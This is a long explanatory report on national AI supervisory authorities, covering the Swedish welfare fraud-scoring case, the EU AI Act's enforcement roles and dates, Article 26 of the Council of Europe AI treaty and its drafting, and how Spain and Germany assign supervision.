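# National supervisory authorities for AI: powers, funding, independence and coordination

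## What a national AI supervisory authority is

A national supervisory authority for AI is a public body with legal power to check whether AI systems comply with the law and to act when they do not. It supervises the companies that build these systems and the companies and public offices that use them. Some countries give the whole task to one body, while others divide it among existing regulators for telecommunications, medicines or personal data. European discussions of the subject usually refer to two legal texts from 2024: the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a human rights treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in September, and the AI Act, a European Union regulation. Both texts leave most decisions about the design of an authority to the state that sets it up.

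### A welfare agency in Sweden

In 2013 Försäkringskassan, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency, introduced a machine-learning system that gave benefit applicants a risk score and triggered a fraud investigation if the score was high enough, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*. The benefits included compensation for parents who stay home from work with a sick child. The non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2024) and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet later obtained data on more than 6,000 people whom the system had flagged in 2017. They found that it flagged women, migrants, low earners and people without a university education too often. People in these groups who had done nothing wrong were also more likely than others to be flagged. Payments stopped or slowed while investigators examined a parent's case, and most parents did not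 know that an algorithm had selected them.

The agency denied wrongdoing. The official in charge of the algorithm argued that being investigated is no disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. The data also date from 2017, so they are of little use for judging how the system behaved in its last years.

Suppose one of those parents wants to know what happened. Somebody has to be able to inspect the system, somebody has to be able to stop it, and somebody owes the parent an answer. Several Swedish public bodies had a claim to part of this work.

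The social insurance inspectorate, ISF, obtained the data first. In 2018 it concluded that the algorithm "does not meet equal treatment", in Amnesty International's English wording. Försäkringskassan called the analysis flawed and was still using a machine-learning risk profile in 2025. Its own data protection officer questioned the system's legality in 2020, also without visible effect.

The data protection authority, IMY, opened a case in June 2025 after reading the Lighthouse article. Its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), asked Försäkringskassan to describe any AI system it used, whose data went into it and for how long, and to hand over its data protection impact assessment if it had made one. Försäkringskassan had a legal duty to answer, and IMY could have ended the case with a reprimand, an order or a fine. Försäkringskassan replied on 5 September that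 it had stopped using the risk profile a little over a month earlier and had no current plans to bring it back. IMY closed the case on 18 November. Its decision, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), gives one paragraph of reasoning, which says that the processing IMY meant to examine had ceased, so there was no reason to investigate further. IMY did not rule on whether the scoring had been lawful.

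Försäkringskassan stopped the system and told Computer Weekly that it did so to assess whether the profile complied with the AI Act. But the parent still has no answer. In Socialdepartementet's *Svar på fråga 2024/25:728* (2025), a written reply to a member of parliament, the responsible minister pointed out that people who feel discriminated against can complain to the Equality Ombudsman. To do that, they would have to know about the algorithm, and most of them did not.

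### The kinds of body

Most European countries have the same types of bodies as those in the Swedish case, and each type encounters a different part of the problem.

A data protection authority is the independent national regulator of personal data use. It usually has the strongest powers of the older bodies, but its jurisdiction is tied to personal data. It can examine whether an agency had a legal basis for using a parent's records in a model, and it has much less authority over an AI system that harms people without processing information about them.

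An equality body deals with discrimination by promoting equal treatment and helping victims. In Sweden this is the Equality Ombudsman. Some of its work is preventive. For example, the Swedish government reported in a reply to the national audit office that it had asked the ombudsman to help public agencies examine the risk of ethnic discrimination in their own operations.

A national human rights institution has a broader remit and often weaker powers. It is a state-funded, independent body with a legal mandate to protect and promote human rights, and much of its influence comes from research, advice and public criticism. A Danish case closely resembles the Swedish one. Denmark's welfare authorities use data mining to select people for fraud checks. According to the Pulitzer Center, about 8 percent of the nearly 50,000 cases that the data mining unit selected in 2022 led to some form of punishment.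 The Danish Institute for Human Rights and the Danish data protection authority both criticised the scale of the data collection.

Sector regulators supervise one field, such as banking, medicines or social insurance, and know it well, but their powers vary widely. A financial supervisor can typically impose penalties, while Sweden's social insurance inspectorate reviews and reports. In 2026 the inspectorate published a study of automation and AI in social insurance, and Försäkringskassan (2026), the agency that administers social insurance, responded that it had no comments.

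The AI Act adds two roles that come from European product law. A *market surveillance authority* checks AI systems that are already on the market or in use. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, explains that this authority can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. It can also have a system corrected or withdrawn. The same kind of authority takes unsafe toys and electrical goods off the shelves.

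A *notifying authority* approves and monitors the organisations that, for a fee, test and certify AI systems before sale. It does not examine the systems itself. Once the authority has approved an organisation and informed the Commission and the other member states, that organisation becomes a "notified body".

Notified bodies do not assess most high-risk systems, though. They certify only some biometric systems, such as certain uses of face recognition, and AI in products that already needed outside certification, such as many medical devices. The developer of a welfare scoring system assesses its own work, so the first outsider whose job under the AI Act is to check the system is the market surveillance authority, which may do so after the system has already started scoring people.

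### Supervision, advice, promotion and testing

Many public bodies with "AI" in their name have no supervisory role. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks how EU states carry out the AI Act, lists many of them alongside the actual authorities. Austria has an advisory board of researchers and business people, Hungary's AI Council is also advisory, and Sweden's AI Council exists to strengthen the country's competitiveness in AI. Some governments also fund research institutes that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Their staff may understand a model better than any regulator does, but unless a statute gives them more power, they depend on the developer's cooperation for access and can only report what they find.

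A supervisory authority can demand documents from an unwilling organisation and order it to change or stop what it is doing. These powers distinguish it from an adviser, a promoter or a laboratory, which has to rely on persuasion.

The test is easier to apply to tasks than to organisations, because governments often combine supervision and promotion. In February 2026 the German cabinet adopted a draft AI Market Surveillance and Innovation Promotion Act, which would make the Federal Network Agency the market surveillance and notifying authority. Lithuania made its Innovation Agency the notifying authority. The AI Act itself mixes the roles to some extent. It allows national authorities to give guidance to small companies, and it requires each member state to have at least one "regulatory sandbox", a controlled setting in which developers try out systems under an authority's supervision, running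 by 2 August 2027. Such advice can help a company comply, but combining the roles becomes a problem when the people who decide whether to open an investigation answer to people whose success depends on how many AI firms the country attracts.

### A human rights treaty and a product safety law

The Framework Convention binds states and is also open to the EU, which ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). A government that becomes a party promises the other parties that activities involving AI, from a system's design to its retirement, will be consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the drafters wanted existing human rights obligations to hold when AI is involved and did not intend to create new rights. They left the economic and market aspects of AI aside. The report is a guide to the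 treaty and is not a binding interpretation of it.

Each party must apply the treaty's provisions to public authorities and to private contractors acting on their behalf. For the rest of the private sector, it must address the risks but may choose how, and it must declare its choice. A welfare agency like Försäkringskassan falls under the stricter rule, and the distribution of welfare benefits is one of the drafters' examples of where AI can do harm. The treaty also obliges each party to have effective oversight of compliance, which is a national authority's role.

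The AI Act applies directly to companies and public bodies. Its first stated purpose, in Article 1, is to improve the functioning of the internal market, while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act). The main duties fall on the *provider*, who develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and on the *deployer*, who uses it in a professional capacity. A public agency can be either, or both if it builds a tool for its own use.

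The machinery is that of a product safety law. For a high-risk system, meaning one that the Act subjects to its strictest duties because of its use, the sequence runs roughly as follows:

1. The provider builds the system to meet set requirements, on matters such as data quality, accuracy and documentation.
2. The provider shows that the system meets them, by its own assessment or through a notified body, and affixes the CE mark, the sign of conformity familiar from toys and appliances.
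3. The provider keeps monitoring the system in use and reports serious incidents.
4. The market surveillance authority checks, and can order a correction, a withdrawal or a recall.

Under the AI Act, an official asks whether the scoring system and its documentation meet the requirements and whether the deployer used it properly, while under human rights law the official asks whether the state treated the individual parent fairly and offered a remedy. A system can have complete documentation and an acceptable error rate, and an agency can still use it in a way that burdens migrant mothers without good reason. A provider can also neglect its documentation without violating anyone's rights.

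The AI Act partly covers fundamental rights. Its definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU obligations that protect those rights, and bodies that enforce such obligations can get documents through the market surveillance authority. But an inspector trained on product files may not recognise indirect discrimination, and a state that wants one authority to serve both texts has to plan for that.

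### Who enforces the AI Act, and from when

National authorities supervise most AI systems. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and many other applications. Since July 2026 it has also been the sole supervisor of some systems built on those models.

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their market surveillance and notifying authorities. By 17 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, nine of the 27 had named both, twelve had made partial progress and six had named neither.

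This delay helped to change the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, moved the dates for high-risk systems, and the lawmakers gave two main reasons: technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities. The current dates are these:

| What applies | From |
|---|---|
| Original bans on certain practices, such as some forms of social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
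| New bans concerning AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for systems listed by use, for example in hiring, policing or welfare | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The duties for hiring, policing and welfare systems would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026. If a high-risk system was in lawful use before the start date for its type, the duties generally apply only after a significant change in its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A welfare agency that starts using a high-risk scoring system in autumn 2027 and leaves the design unchanged could run it for almost three years before those duties apply. Data protection and equality law cover it in the meantime, which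 is one reason the older bodies still matter.

### Four design questions

Anyone who sets up or judges a national AI supervisory authority has to consider its form and independence, its powers, its resources and its coordination with other bodies. The Swedish case suggests that these should be considered together.

The inspectorate was independent enough of Försäkringskassan to publish an unwelcome finding, and it had the data to support it. But it had no power to make the agency act on the finding, so the agency could disagree and carry on. IMY had that legal power, but it opened its case almost seven months after the newspaper investigation and never tested the model. Testing requires specialist skills, and Lighthouse Reports drew on eight academic experts for its fairness analysis. An authority without comparable skills would largely have to trust the agency's description of its own algorithm,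 however broad its right to demand documents.

Money and staff do not help a supervisor much either if the people who control them have a stake in the systems it supervises. The Swedish government estimates that the welfare system wrongly pays out 15 to 20 billion kronor each year, and it wants accurate checks. That aim is legitimate, but it gives ministers a stake in tools that a supervisor might have to stop. If ministers can also instruct the supervisor or cut its budget, it may not use its powers in the cases that matter most to them.

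Coordination can fail even when each authority does its own job well. A Swedish government inquiry proposed that the telecoms regulator supervise AI in public benefits and that the data protection authority, IMY, supervise it in law enforcement. Försäkringskassan, which pays benefits and also looks for fraud, responded to the proposal in *Betänkandet Anpassningar till AI-förordningen* (2026). It agreed with IMY that the split risks overlap and warned of very complex questions about where one remit ends and the other begins. A fraud-scoring model like the one Försäkringskassan had just retired could fall to either authority. Each might wait for the other to act, or both might investigate and make different demands of the agency. A parent with a complaint would first have to work out where to send it.

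## What the Council of Europe treaty requires of each state

The Framework Convention covers national oversight in a single article, Article 26, which has four short paragraphs. A government that ratifies the treaty commits to having at least one domestic body check whether the country complies with it. The treaty is not yet in force, but its text is final, so a government that plans to ratify can already compare its institutions with the requirements.

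### Article 26, paragraph by paragraph

The treaty that the Council of Europe (2024) adopted on 17 May 2024 obliges each party to "establish or designate one or more effective mechanisms" to oversee compliance with it. A mechanism can be a new AI regulator, an existing regulator with a wider remit, or several bodies that divide the work. The *Explanatory Report* (Council of Europe, 2024) says that every party already has bodies that protect human rights in some field, and that each party should review these first. It may then expand or reassign their functions or, if appropriate, create a new mechanism.

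Under the second paragraph, a party must ensure that its mechanisms work independently and impartially and have the powers, expertise and resources they need. This is the firmest part of the article because it lacks the qualifiers, such as "where practicable" or "as appropriate", that soften many other duties in the treaty. The drafters use "independence" to mean functional independence, which a body inside the government can also have. Expertise includes knowledge of human rights as well as technical knowledge, and the drafters believe that powers, expertise and resources help keep a body independent.

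The treaty paragraph does not list the powers a body must have, so the test is whether the body can do its job. A state would struggle to show that it had the necessary powers if its only mechanism resembled the Swedish social insurance inspectorate, which could criticise the welfare algorithm but not stop it. It would also struggle to show the necessary expertise if it relied on a data protection authority with no staff able to test a model.

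The third and fourth paragraphs impose much weaker duties, which concern cooperation. Where practicable, a party with several mechanisms must take measures to help them work together, and a party whose mechanisms are separate from its existing human rights structures must promote cooperation between the two. The drafters have in mind data protection authorities, equality bodies and national human rights institutions, and they expect many countries to share the work among several authorities. Their commentary is slightly firmer than the article because it omits "where practicable", but it is not binding. A government could argue that secrecy rules make it impracticable for two authorities to exchange case files, but it could not use impracticability as a reason for not having an independent mechanism.

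The text is somewhat unclear about what a mechanism oversees. Nearly all of the treaty's duties fall on states, which must adopt or maintain measures on matters such as transparency, equality and remedies, and a company cannot breach the treaty. On a literal reading, a body that oversees compliance with the treaty is therefore checking on its own government. The second paragraph adds that the mechanism oversees the obligations "as given effect by the Parties", which in practice means the national laws and policies that carry out the treaty. If those laws and policies require little of agencies and companies, even a well-funded and independent body has little to enforce.

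Article 26 leaves everything else to the state. It has no rules on who appoints the head of the body, how long that person serves or who sets the budget. It also sets no deadline, although each party must report on its implementation of the treaty within two years of joining. But a party cannot opt out of the article. The treaty allows only one reservation, for federal states whose central government has limited authority over the regions, and even then the central government must comply.

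Article 14, on remedies, covers some of the work that people expect from a supervisory authority. For AI systems that can significantly affect human rights, a party must have measures to ensure that the relevant information is documented and reaches the bodies authorised to see it. Affected people must have enough information to contest a decision and an effective way to complain to "competent authorities". For the Swedish parents, this article might matter more than Article 26. But the article requires informing affected people only "where appropriate and applicable", so a government has some room to argue that telling parents about a fraud model would help people cheat.

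### How the text changed between 2021 and 2024

The idea of a national authority is older than the treaty's first draft. CAHAI, a Council of Europe committee that studied what a treaty on AI might contain, adopted its final paper in December 2021, and the ministers' representatives took it up the following February. The Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022) proposed that the negotiators consider provisions on "national supervisory authorities". The treaty itself would then have defined the authorities' powers, tasks and functioning, and ensured their expertise, independence, money and staff.

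The chair of the negotiating committee, the CAI, then wrote a first full text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft* (2022), dated 30 June. Article 18 gave the national supervisory authorities the main task of overseeing the rules on risk and impact assessment. They had to be independent and impartial, with sufficient resources and properly trained staff. The article also required states to have efficient procedures for imposing a moratorium or ban on an AI system. Another article banned certain uses outright, including some forms of social scoring that determine access to essential services.

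By January 2023, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft* (2023) no longer contained the outright bans. Its Article 29 kept the authorities, their main task and the conditions on independence and resources. The chair had moved the moratorium into the article on risk management, which only required states to make a moratorium possible. Neither this draft nor the earlier one included a general requirement that the authorities have the powers they need.

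On 7 July 2023, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) changed the name from national supervisory authorities to "effective oversight mechanisms". The article had four paragraphs that closely resemble the final ones, and an asterisk marked it as a proposal by the chair that the committee had not yet discussed. The committee evidently found it acceptable, because the article stood almost word for word as it does today when the Council of Europe (2023) published the results of the second reading on 18 December. It had none of the square brackets that marked unsettled wording elsewhere in the draft. The published drafts do not show who wanted the new name or why.

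Article 26 became stronger in some respects and weaker in others during drafting. The authorities proposed in January 2023 would mainly have overseen risk and impact assessments, while the final mechanisms oversee compliance with every obligation in the treaty. The final text also adds a requirement that these mechanisms have the necessary powers, and two paragraphs on cooperation. However, it does not specify a recognisable type of institution or adopt CAHAI's idea of defining the institution's powers in the treaty.

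The clearer losses are in neighbouring articles. In the December 2023 draft, a bracketed clause would have let people complain to the oversight mechanism, but the final text refers only to "competent authorities", which may be different bodies. The same draft had a bracketed article protecting whistleblowers, which the final treaty omits. Whistleblowers are often the only way for a supervisor to learn about an undeclared system. The negotiators also softened the duty on bans. The two 2023 drafts that followed January's required states to set up mechanisms for a moratorium or ban, while the final treaty requires them to assess whether a moratorium or ban is needed.

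### What the human rights bodies asked for

In spring 2023, before the change of name, the European networks of national human rights institutions (ENNHRI) and equality bodies (Equinet) sent the negotiators detailed comments on the oversight chapter. Together they represented more than 60 public bodies in over 40 countries. They had a stake in the outcome, because their members might take on the new task or have to share their field with whoever did.

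In the *Joint ENNHRI-Equinet Statement to the Council of Europe Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, the two networks welcomed the draft treaty's requirement of independence and the freedom to designate existing bodies, but they considered the rest of the draft too weak and asked for a minimum set of powers. The table compares their main requests with the treaty.

| What ENNHRI and Equinet asked for | What the final treaty gives |
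|---|---|
| Powers of investigation and intervention | "Necessary powers", with no list |
| Power to handle individual complaints | A possibility to complain to "competent authorities", which need not be the oversight mechanism |
| Power to issue decisions on violations | No mention |
| Power to impose administrative sanctions, as appropriate | No mention |
| Access to all necessary information, including source code, under strict confidentiality | Documentation for bodies "authorised to access that information", with no mention of source code |
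| Formal and functional independence | Independent and impartial exercise of duties, which the drafters read as functional independence |
| A duty to inform and consult when risks to human rights appear, within a framework for cooperation with human rights bodies | Measures to promote effective cooperation, where practicable |
| Consultation of civil society, experts and affected people before a state chooses its authority, and in the authority's later work | No rule for the authority, only a general duty to seek public discussion of important questions about AI |

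The networks did not expect all of this in the treaty itself. For instance, they wanted the point about source code in the explanatory report, but the commentary on Article 26 does not include it. The draft they saw also had a clause stating that the new authorities' powers would not affect those of existing authorities, but the final Article 26 has no such clause.

Article 22 allows parties to give more protection than the treaty requires, so a state can still grant every power in the left-hand column. This makes the table a reasonable checklist for a government writing its own law. The table is less useful for showing that a state has breached the treaty, because the government can argue that its authority can do its job without a particular power.

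### What flexibility gained and what it cost

The negotiators wanted a treaty that countries outside Europe could join. CAHAI had recommended this in 2021, partly because AI companies and researchers work across borders. Eleven states outside the Council of Europe took part in the talks, and five have since signed: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. These countries have very different legal systems and supervise companies in different ways, so a treaty that demanded a single AI regulator with the power to fine might have kept some of them out. Article 26 lets them divide the work among their existing regulators.

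The Council of Europe's explanatory report says the treaty leaves the choice of measures to each state because legal systems differ and AI has a very wide range of uses. According to the report, a state can do just as well by keeping existing measures as by adopting new ones. But states may choose how they carry out their international human rights obligations only if the result conforms to those obligations. A government that assigns supervision to an office without staff therefore cannot defend itself merely by saying it was free to choose the office.

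Much of the public criticism concerned rights and scope more than authorities. A civil society statement published by the digital rights group Digitale Gesellschaft (2023) in July 2023 warned against reformulating rights from other conventions "as mere principles". This objection also matters for oversight. One of the treaty's principles is respect for human dignity, and an inspector cannot easily test whether a scoring system meets it without a more specific national rule. The treaty does not ensure that all parties will write rules of similar strength.

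Article 26 sets no common minimum for oversight powers. One party may have an authority that can order a welfare agency to switch off a model, while another has an ombudsman who can only recommend it, and both may report that their mechanism is effective. The treaty creates no court to decide between them. States settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and the Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of the treaty's members, can make non-binding recommendations. Article 26 is probably most useful to citizens as an argument in their national parliament or courts.

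Giving states flexibility over the form of the authority is easier to defend than giving them flexibility over its powers. How many bodies a country needs depends on its administration, but any such body will need the power to get documents from an unwilling agency.

### How other treaties word the same duty

Older treaties often leave the form of the supervisory body open too, but are more specific about its powers. The most similar is Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's data protection convention as amended in 2018, from which the two networks drew many of their requests. Its Article 15 also lets a state choose between one authority and several. But the authorities must have powers to investigate, intervene and issue decisions on violations, which may include administrative sanctions, and they must deal with individual complaints. Governments must consult them on proposed measures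 involving the processing of personal data, and the authorities may neither seek nor accept instructions.

By contrast, the 2002 Optional Protocol to the UN Convention against Torture obliges each party to have one or more independent "national preventive mechanisms", normally within one year. These bodies visit prisons, police stations and other places where the state holds people. They cannot give orders, but the authorities must examine their recommendations and discuss them with the mechanisms. Their strength is their access. They choose which places to visit, interview detainees in private, and can see information about how many people the state holds and how it treats them. A comparable clause for AI would have named the systems, records and staff that a mechanism can demand to see.

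Article 8 of the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety is about as short as Article 26 and similarly worded. It requires a state to have a nuclear regulator with adequate authority, competence, money and staff. Unlike Article 26, it also requires an effective separation between the regulator and any organisation that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The Framework Convention does not expressly forbid a government from having the same agency supervise and promote AI, as long as the supervision stays independent and impartial. The short wording of Article 8 also causes fewer problems, because Article 7 requires licensing, inspection and enforcement, which makes the regulator's work fairly clear.

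The negotiators of Convention 108+ agreed on a list of powers for supervisory authorities, even though personal data are used in almost every sector. A single list is probably harder to write for AI, with uses ranging from welfare scoring to medical devices, than for narrow subjects such as prisons and reactors, but Convention 108+ suggests that it can be done.

### What the mandate may leave out

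Article 3 determines what a state's oversight mechanism must cover. It applies the treaty in full to public authorities and their contractors, so an agency cannot escape oversight by buying its scoring model from a company. The drafters count municipalities, independent public bodies and private persons who exercise official authority as public authorities. This part of the treaty covers any system that has the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, which is a wider category than the AI Act's high-risk systems. An EU country whose mechanism looks only at high-risk systems could therefore leave some systems covered by the treaty without oversight.

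The looser rule for other private actors was a compromise. CAHAI's paper and the first two drafts treated public and private actors alike, but by December 2023 the negotiators had three competing options. Under the final text, a party declares either that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to these actors or that it will take "other appropriate measures". PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, welcomed the finished draft but recalled that it had always wanted the treaty to cover private actors.

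Three declarations appear in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a public register of signatures and ratifications, and they differ a good deal:

- Norway declared when it signed in 2024 that it will apply Chapters II to VI, which contain the treaty's principles and most of its obligations, to private actors.
- The EU made the same choice when it ratified in 2026, but it will do so by implementing the AI Act. It added that other EU law may contribute.
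- Ukraine chose other appropriate measures when it signed in 2025, and it did not name any.

If Norway ratifies, it will have to apply the principles on equality and transparency to a private bank that uses an AI model to decide on loans. In the EU, such a bank's duties come mainly from the AI Act, so the postponement of the Act's high-risk duties also delays part of what the EU has promised under the treaty. A Ukrainian bank's duties would depend on measures that Ukraine's declaration leaves open. The drafters accept even voluntary measures, although they expect parties taking this approach to develop it over time. A party can amend its declaration at any time.

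The choice does not remove the private sector from oversight, because it concerns only Chapters II to VI, while Article 26 is in Chapter VII and refers to all the obligations in the treaty. A party like Ukraine would still have to address private-sector risks, and its oversight mechanism would still have to check whether it does, though against fewer requirements.

National security is a bigger gap. A party does not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out, though it must still respect international law and its own democratic institutions. Most of the options in the December 2023 draft referred to "essential" national security interests, but the final text omits that word. Non-governmental organisations objected to such exceptions early on. ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023)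 announced a joint call for a broad scope without blanket exemptions for defence or national security. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Shares Draft for International AI Treaty*, experts and organisations later asked the parliamentary assembly for amendments on the private sector and on systems with an ambiguous "national security" label.

Ordinary police work stays within the treaty's scope as long as national security is not at stake, and so do the civilian uses of a system that also has a security use. If the police use a face recognition system to find shoplifters and the security service uses it to find spies, the mechanism has to cover the police use but may have to ignore the security service's. Article 3 does not specify who decides whether a particular use is within the scope. If the security service decides alone, the mechanism may never learn that the system exists, so national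 law should give the decision, or at least a review of it, to someone else.

The treaty does not cover defence. The wording of this exclusion comes from the Council of Europe's statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's work. The treaty also does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A hospital that tests an unfinished triage model on real patients would probably fall under that exception. Once a developer makes a system available, its design and development should in principle also comply with the treaty, so an oversight mechanism can review choices the developer made before release.

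### Signatures and ratifications

Albania signed the treaty on 15 June 2026 and became the 21st signatory, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database still listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026: 15 Council of Europe members, five non-member states and the EU. Only the EU had ratified the treaty. No EU country has signed separately, but under EU law, agreements the EU concludes also bind its member states.

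The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The first drafts required six, with at least four from members. The EU's ratification counts towards the five, but the EU is not a member, so four more are needed, including at least three from member states. Once three months have passed after the fifth ratification, the treaty enters into force on the first day of the following month. Even if all four had arrived the day after the October count, the treaty could not enter into force before 1 February 2027.

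Some websites report that the treaty is already in force, or give a date for its entry into force that has passed. According to Werner's August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024), the treaty had enough ratifications, including those of the United Kingdom, France and Norway, and would enter into force on 1 November 2025. The Dutch register lists the United Kingdom and Norway only as signatories and does not list France.

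Until the treaty enters into force, it has no parties, so no state has a duty under Article 26 to set up an oversight mechanism. EU countries still have to name their authorities under the AI Act. Signatories such as Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom can use the time before ratification to decide which body would oversee compliance with the treaty.

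## Choosing a new agency, an existing regulator or several regulators

A government that needs an AI authority can create a new agency, expand the remit of an existing regulator, or divide the work among several regulators. The AI Act, like the Framework Convention, leaves this choice to the state. Pinto (2025) notes in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* that the state may decide according to its "organisational characteristics and needs".

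Few governments choose only one of these options. Banks, medicines and aircraft had supervisors long before AI laws were proposed, and governments rarely take AI in those fields away from them. The main decision is therefore which body should be the default authority, responsible for every AI system that the law does not assign to another body. This choice matters a great deal for systems like the Swedish fraud model, because welfare agencies often have no regulator of their own that can give them orders.

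### What speaks for each model

A new agency can recruit AI specialists from the start and design its procedures for the new law, with no older duties competing for its attention. Pinto acknowledges this advantage but expects a new body to lose time organising itself and finding its place among other regulators. A new agency also starts without contacts in any sector, and parliament usually has to pass a founding law before the agency can hire anyone.

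An existing regulator already has staff, a budget and a legal department. Many governments have chosen their telecoms regulator. Cullen International's *Only a few EU countries have designated competent authorities* (2026), a survey of 19 countries, lists nine that did so for enforcement work, some only in draft laws. These regulators are used to checking technical equipment and dealing with large companies, but they have much less experience of deciding questions such as whether a benefits office treated migrant mothers fairly.

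According to Pinto, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, recommended its own members in July 2024 as market surveillance authorities for high-risk systems and as each country's contact point. It argued that they are independent, have the legal and technical skills, and know the subject from their existing work. Developers would also deal with one authority for data protection and AI. The French and Polish authorities publicly took the same position.

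The Board's members would gain powers from this arrangement, so its advice is not neutral. But the AI Act partly supports its argument, because for many high-risk systems in policing, migration and justice, a state must appoint either a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence.

Officials who drafted the German law argued that data protection authorities concentrate on fundamental rights and that leaving them out would remove barriers to innovation. This concern may be reasonable for a ministry that wants more AI companies, but it is a weak argument under the Framework Convention, which requires expertise in human rights. A better objection is that an official experienced in privacy complaints may not know how to check an AI component in a medical device. The Swedish case is also a reason for some caution, since IMY had independence and strong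 powers but closed its file without testing the model.

Sector regulators know how people in their field use a system and what goes wrong when it fails. A financial supervisor understands credit risk, and a medicines agency understands clinical evidence. But each also needs people who can examine a model, and such people are scarce. Every additional regulator also makes it harder to decide which one is responsible for a given system.

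| | New AI agency | Existing regulator as default | Data protection authority as default | Sector regulators only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of set-up | Slow | Fairly fast once the law passes | Fairly fast once the law passes | Fast to name, slower to get every body working |
| Technical depth | Can be high, after recruitment | Good on equipment and networks | Good on data, weaker on products | Thin unless the regulators share experts |
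| Knowledge of the sector | Low at first | High in its own field | Some knowledge of many fields | High |
| Rights expertise | Depends on recruitment | Usually low | High on privacy, lower on discrimination | Varies widely |
| Risk of gaps | Low if it is the default authority | Low | Low if its AI remit extends beyond personal data | High |
| Cost | High start-up costs | Moderate | Moderate | Hidden in many budgets, with duplicated specialists |

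For a human rights treaty, gaps in supervision and expertise in human rights probably deserve the most weight. An authority that lacks engineers can borrow them from a university or another regulator, but an AI system outside every regulator's remit gets no supervision.

### Spain's new agency

Spain decided on a new agency before the EU adopted the AI Act. A budget law of December 2021 authorised the government to set up AESIA, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence, and the cabinet approved its statute in August 2023. *Real Decreto 729/2023* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2023), which contains the statute, makes AESIA a state agency with its own legal personality, its own assets and autonomy in its management. The agency comes under the digital ministry and is based in A Coruña.

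The agency therefore had almost two years to prepare for the EU's deadline of 2 August 2025. On that date it was due to start supervising and penalising practices the AI Act bans, according to La Voz de Ibiza's *The Spanish Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Agency will start sanctioning in August 2025*. The general division of labour needed another law, which has taken much longer.

A draft from March 2025 gave most of the sensitive or heavily regulated fields to other bodies. ESMARTCITY (2025) reported that the data protection agency would supervise migration and asylum systems linked to the security forces, and the judges' governing council would supervise AI in the courts. The electoral board would cover AI in elections, the Bank of Spain would cover credit scoring, and two other financial supervisors would cover insurance and capital markets. AESIA would supervise the remaining fields.

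The cabinet sent the bill to parliament on 26 May 2026 (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026). Members could propose amendments until 30 June (Boletín Oficial de las Cortes Generales, *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza*, 2026), and the bill was still in parliament in August. A summary by the consultancy Management Solutions (2026) describes a "distributed" model, in which specialised authorities supervise their own fields while AESIA coordinates them and serves as the contact point. A directorate-general for AI would be the notifying authority.

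Spain paid the start-up costs of a new agency and still had to negotiate with the older regulators. Starting early had some benefits. The ministry points out that Spain ran a regulatory sandbox before EU law required one, and a supervisor can learn a lot about real systems from one. But a country that founds an agency to avoid arguments over who supervises what will probably have them anyway.

### Germany's network regulator

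Germany chose the Bundesnetzagentur, the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications, energy, post and railways. The law took effect on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the EU's deadline. Its text, in the Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), makes the Bundesnetzagentur the market surveillance authority wherever the law does not name another. The exceptions are long:

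- Authorities that already check products such as toys and medical devices also check the AI in them.
- BaFin, the financial supervisor, covers AI directly connected with the financial activities it regulates.
- Each federal state decides who supervises AI in its own public bodies.
- State authorities also supervise AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising.
- An independent chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur covers sensitive uses such as policing and border control.

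The Bundesnetzagentur supervises the rest, including certain systems in education, critical infrastructure and worker management. It calls this a "hybrid approach" and argues that companies keep their existing contacts while the body with the most relevant expertise does the checking (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

Suppose a federal benefits agency and a city government buy the same fraud-scoring model. The Bundesnetzagentur would supervise the federal agency's use of it, and whichever authority the city's state has chosen would supervise the city's use. If the two authorities disagree about the model, a family's protection could depend on which office pays its benefit.

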